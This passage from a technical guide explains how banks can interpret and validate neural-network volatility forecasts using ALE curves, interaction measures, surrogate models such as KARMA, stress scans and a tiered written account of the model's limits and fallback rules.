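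Apley tested the methods on 200 artificial cases with two closely correlated inputs and a known answer. Across 50 neural networks, each trained on a fresh sample, the ALE curves were always close to the true effects. Many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful. ALE also takes less computation, requiring 500 forecasts for 250 days and 50 points on the curve, compared with 12,500 for partial dependence.

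ALE has two limits that matter for volatility. The curve ends at the highest observed value, so in the example it gives no information about $D$ above 40. When inputs interact strongly, the curve for a single input can also mislead, even if it is calculated correctly. Apley warns against interpreting such curves in isolation.

### Measuring interactions

To measure an interaction, the analyst checks whether the effect of one input depends on the level of another. For $D$ moving from $d_0$ to $d_1$ and $W$ from $w_0$ to $w_1$, with $M$ fixed, the interaction is

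$$\Delta=\big[f(d_1,w_1)-f(d_0,w_1)\big]-\big[f(d_1,w_0)-f(d_0,w_0)\big]$$

If the two inputs do not interact, $\Delta$ is zero. In the example, raising $D$ from 40 to 80 adds 52 points when $W$ is 60 but only 36 when $W$ is 40, so $\Delta$ is 16 points. This calculation takes only four runs of the model. The analyst should check that all four combinations of $D$ and $W$ are possible, as they are here.

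ALE extends the idea to the whole data set. Apley divides the ranges of the two inputs into a grid, averages $\Delta$ over the days in each cell and accumulates the averages across the grid. The last step removes each input's separate effect, so the surface shows only the interaction between the two.

The method needs much more data than a single curve does. A 20-by-20 grid has 400 cells, so ten years of daily data average about six days per cell. Because $D$ and $W$ tend to move together, most days fall near the diagonal and many cells are empty. The top corner, where both inputs are high, contains only a few crisis days, so the surface is least reliable where the interaction is largest. A validator can use the surface to find pairs of inputs that interact, then measure the effect in a crisis by running the model on chosen histories.

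### Surrogate models

A surrogate is a simple model that imitates the network. The analyst runs the network on many histories and fits a regression or a small decision tree to its forecasts, not to realised volatility. LIME does this near one case, whereas a global surrogate covers the whole data set. The usual measure of fit is the share of the variation in the network's forecasts $f$ that the surrogate $g$ reproduces:

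$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_t(f_t-g_t)^2}{\sum_t(f_t-\bar f)^2}$$

An account of a model can have a high $R^2$ and still omit an input the model uses. A straight line in $D$ alone fits the example formula with an $R^2$ of 1 over all 250 days, because the sample contains only two distinct kinds of day and a line can pass through any two points. But the line omits $W$, and at $D=80$, $W=60$ and $M=30$ it gives 65%, while the formula gives 118%.

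Real data are more varied, but a milder form of the same problem arises whenever calm days dominate the sample. The analyst should therefore report the surrogate's fit on held-out days, separately for each regime, along with its largest single error. The test should also include constructed crisis histories. If the surrogate is off by 50 points on one of them, its rules do not describe the network under stress, and the bank should say so next to the rules.

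If a surrogate fits the network closely everywhere, the bank should test it as a forecasting model, since it might replace the network. A HAR model with an added interaction would fit the example formula this closely.

### KARMA: a surrogate for sequences

An ordinary surrogate treats each day's inputs as a separate case. *Global Explanations for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting Models via K-Order Markov Approximations* (Tunyi, 2026) introduces KARMA, a surrogate designed for time series. It approximates the forecaster with a Markov chain, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the last $K$ states.

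#### How it works

KARMA first sorts each variable into two to five bins, such as low, medium and high volatility. It then looks for the shortest recent history that the network needs. For each length $K$, it keeps the last $K$ steps, replaces everything older with a baseline $b$ and measures the average change in the forecast:

$$\hat\Delta(K,b)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|f(\text{full history}_i)-f(b,\text{last }K\text{ steps}_i)\big|$$

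It chooses the smallest $K$ for which some baseline keeps this change below a tolerance $\varepsilon$. It therefore selects the baseline that changes the forecasts least, which leaves a bank one fewer choice to exploit.

The next step is to build a table of probabilities. For each recent sequence of bins, the table gives the probability that the network's forecast falls in each bin. A row might state, for example, that after two calm days and one turbulent day, the forecast is "high" 70% of the time. Five kinds of explanation follow from the table:

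- the overall importance of each variable;
- the importance of each variable at each lag;
- the histories after which the forecasts are most unusual;
- the effect of setting one past value to a chosen bin;
- the uncertainty of each row, including a warning where few cases support it.

The result is easy to discuss with a trader, who may already think about what tends to follow a certain run of days. The lag profile can also show a validator whether a network has learned the slow fading of past shocks that the HAR model builds in.

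#### Test results

Tunyi first tested KARMA on five artificial systems with known linear rules. The correlation between its ranking of inputs and the true ranking ranged from 0.77 to 0.94, compared with 0.64 to 0.94 for TimeSHAP. KARMA had an advantage in this test because it used the true history length.

The tests on real data covered electricity transformer temperatures, air pollution in Beijing and exchange rates. Tunyi removed the quarter of time steps that each method ranked highest and measured how far the forecasts moved. On the transformer data, KARMA was best or tied for best for all three network designs. On the Beijing data, integrated gradients beat it for two of the three. On exchange rates, every method scored close to zero. Tunyi attributes this to exchange rates being close to a random walk, which means a network can learn little from their past. Volatility is much more persistent,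 so this result does not imply that KARMA would fail on it, but Tunyi did not test that.

#### Limits in a crisis

Tunyi's description of the network as "provably insensitive" to anything older than the chosen history is too strong for a volatility model, because the criterion is an average over mostly calm days. In the 250-day example, suppose KARMA keeps only the latest day and replaces all earlier days with 15. The forecast changes by 0.08 points on each calm day and by 4.5 points on each stressed day, an average of 0.26. With a tolerance of 0.3 points, the latest day would count as sufficient and KARMA would assign zero importance to all earlier days. A bank should apply the criterion separately to stressed days, or use the largest change instead of the average.

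The bins also hide differences between extreme days. Even with five bins, the top one contains the most volatile fifth of all days, so the table cannot distinguish a day with 40% volatility from one with 80%. More bins would make the table unmanageable, since one variable with five bins and a 22-day history already has about $2\times10^{15}$ possible sequences. By default, KARMA therefore considers only sequences that occur in the data, and a crisis unlike any in the sample does not affect its results. KARMA can help to explain how a network uses the recent past in ordinary markets, but it does not replace testing the network on extreme histories.

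### Scanning stress scenarios

In a stress scan, the validator constructs a series of increasingly severe histories of this kind, runs the network on each and checks whether the forecasts are plausible. The scenarios should specify daily volatilities, so that the weekly and monthly averages are consistent with them. Other inputs, such as the VIX, have to move with the daily values.

When a bank uses a machine-learning model to assess its own capital needs, the ECB also expects the model's outputs under stress to be explainable, plausible and not overly optimistic, according to iason.

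The table shows a scan of the example formula. The last column is the HAR model from the beginning, with coefficients of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 and an intercept of 1.6.

| $D$, $W$, $M$ | Forecast | Of which interaction, points | HAR forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16, 15, 15 | 15.9% | 0.0 | 15.5% |
| 40, 25, 18 | 34.45% | 5.0 | 28.7% |
| 60, 40, 24 | 66.1% | 22.5 | 42.4% |
| 80, 60, 30 | 118.0% | 58.5 | 57.6% |

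The forecast is below the latest day's volatility in the first two rows, as one would expect if shocks fade, but above it in the last two. In the most severe case, the one-day 99% VaR of a €100 million position would be €17.3 million with the formula and €8.4 million with HAR.

A second scan shows the fault more clearly. For a HAR model, the validator can use the coefficients to calculate the level to which forecasts return. For a network, the validator can look for that level by giving the network histories in which volatility has been constant for a month. A sound model should forecast a rise when the constant level is unusually low and a fall when it is unusually high. After a month at 20%, 30% or 60%, the example formula forecasts 20.5%, 33.5% or 96.5% respectively. It forecasts a rise from every level, so it has no normal level to return to. If a bank made longer forecasts by feeding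 each day's forecast back in as the next day's volatility, the forecasts would eventually grow without limit.

None of the local explanations of the 34.45% forecast gave any hint of this, although every one of them was correct.

A scan covers only the scenarios that someone thought of. It shows how the network would respond to a crisis but not what volatility would follow, so the validator also needs data from real crises. A scan can still expose a forecast that levels off, falls or explodes as conditions worsen, and the validator can run one before the bank relies on the network.

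### The written account for the example model

The bank's account of the whole example model should first state that the model forecasts one share index's volatility one day ahead, using the latest daily, weekly and monthly averages of that volatility. It should also give the model's version, the dates of the data and the baseline, which is 15% for every input in this example. A table can then list the main drivers.

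| Input | Effect of a one-point rise | Average attribution, calm days | Average attribution, stressed days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest day, $D$ | +0.4 points after a calm week, +0.6 when $W$ is 25 | 0.4 | 12.5 |
| Weekly average, $W$ | +0.37 points on a calm day, +0.85 when $D$ is 40 | 0.0 | 6.0 |
| Monthly average, $M$ | +0.15 points at any level | 0.0 | 0.45 |

The forecast rises with all three inputs, and the monthly effect is linear. Once the daily and weekly inputs both exceed 15%, the effect of each gets steeper as the other rises. For a real network, the bank would get these figures from ALE curves and direct runs, and it should also report how much they vary between retrained copies.

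The section on stress should include the scan and state its result, which is that forecasts rise faster than volatility in a severe crisis and do not return to a normal level. Only ten of the 250 days were stressed, so the data provide little evidence for the size of the interaction, even at $D=40$.

#### Where the bank should not use the model

The bank should not rely on the model when $D$ is above 40% or $W$ is above 25%, because the sample contains no such days and the scan gives implausible results beyond those limits. It also should not use the model to build up multi-week forecasts. According to iason, the ECB expects a bank's internal policies to define the limitations of machine-learning models clearly. A numerical range is easier to enforce than a general warning about extreme markets.

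The account must also specify what replaces the model outside this range. Using the higher of the HAR forecast and 34.45% until the risk manager has reviewed the position is safer than switching straight to HAR. A straight switch would cut the forecast from 34.45% to 28.7% at the edge of the range, and VaR on the €100 million position would fall by about €0.8 million just as the market got worse.

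#### Which reader gets which part

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that a single explanation method may not be informative enough for a complex model, and that different readers may need several. They also cite advice from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors to match the depth of an explanation to its reader, giving auditors and supervisors more technical information than policyholders. For the example model, the explanations could be divided among readers as follows.

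| Reader | What they receive |
|---|---|
| Trader | Today's attributions measured from yesterday's inputs, and a notice when the model is near the edge of its range |
| Risk manager | The table of drivers, the stress scan and the fallback rule |
| Validator | The full account, all the curves and surrogate fits, and access to the model to rerun them |
| Board and senior managers | A few sentences on the main drivers, the limits and the fallback |
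| Supervisor | The full account, local explanations of individual capital figures and access for the supervisor's own tests |

The board's version could be three sentences, each of which a board member can question without knowing what a Shapley value is: "The forecast follows recent volatility. A turbulent day raises it more if the week has already been turbulent. When volatility passes 40% in a day or 25% over a week, we switch to a simpler model with a minimum level."

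The account applies to only one version of the model. If retraining raised the interaction coefficient to 0.03, as in the earlier example, the attributions on all 240 calm days would stay the same, but the forecast for the most severe scenario would rise from 118% to 147%. The bank should rerun the stress scan and update the account before deploying a retrained version.
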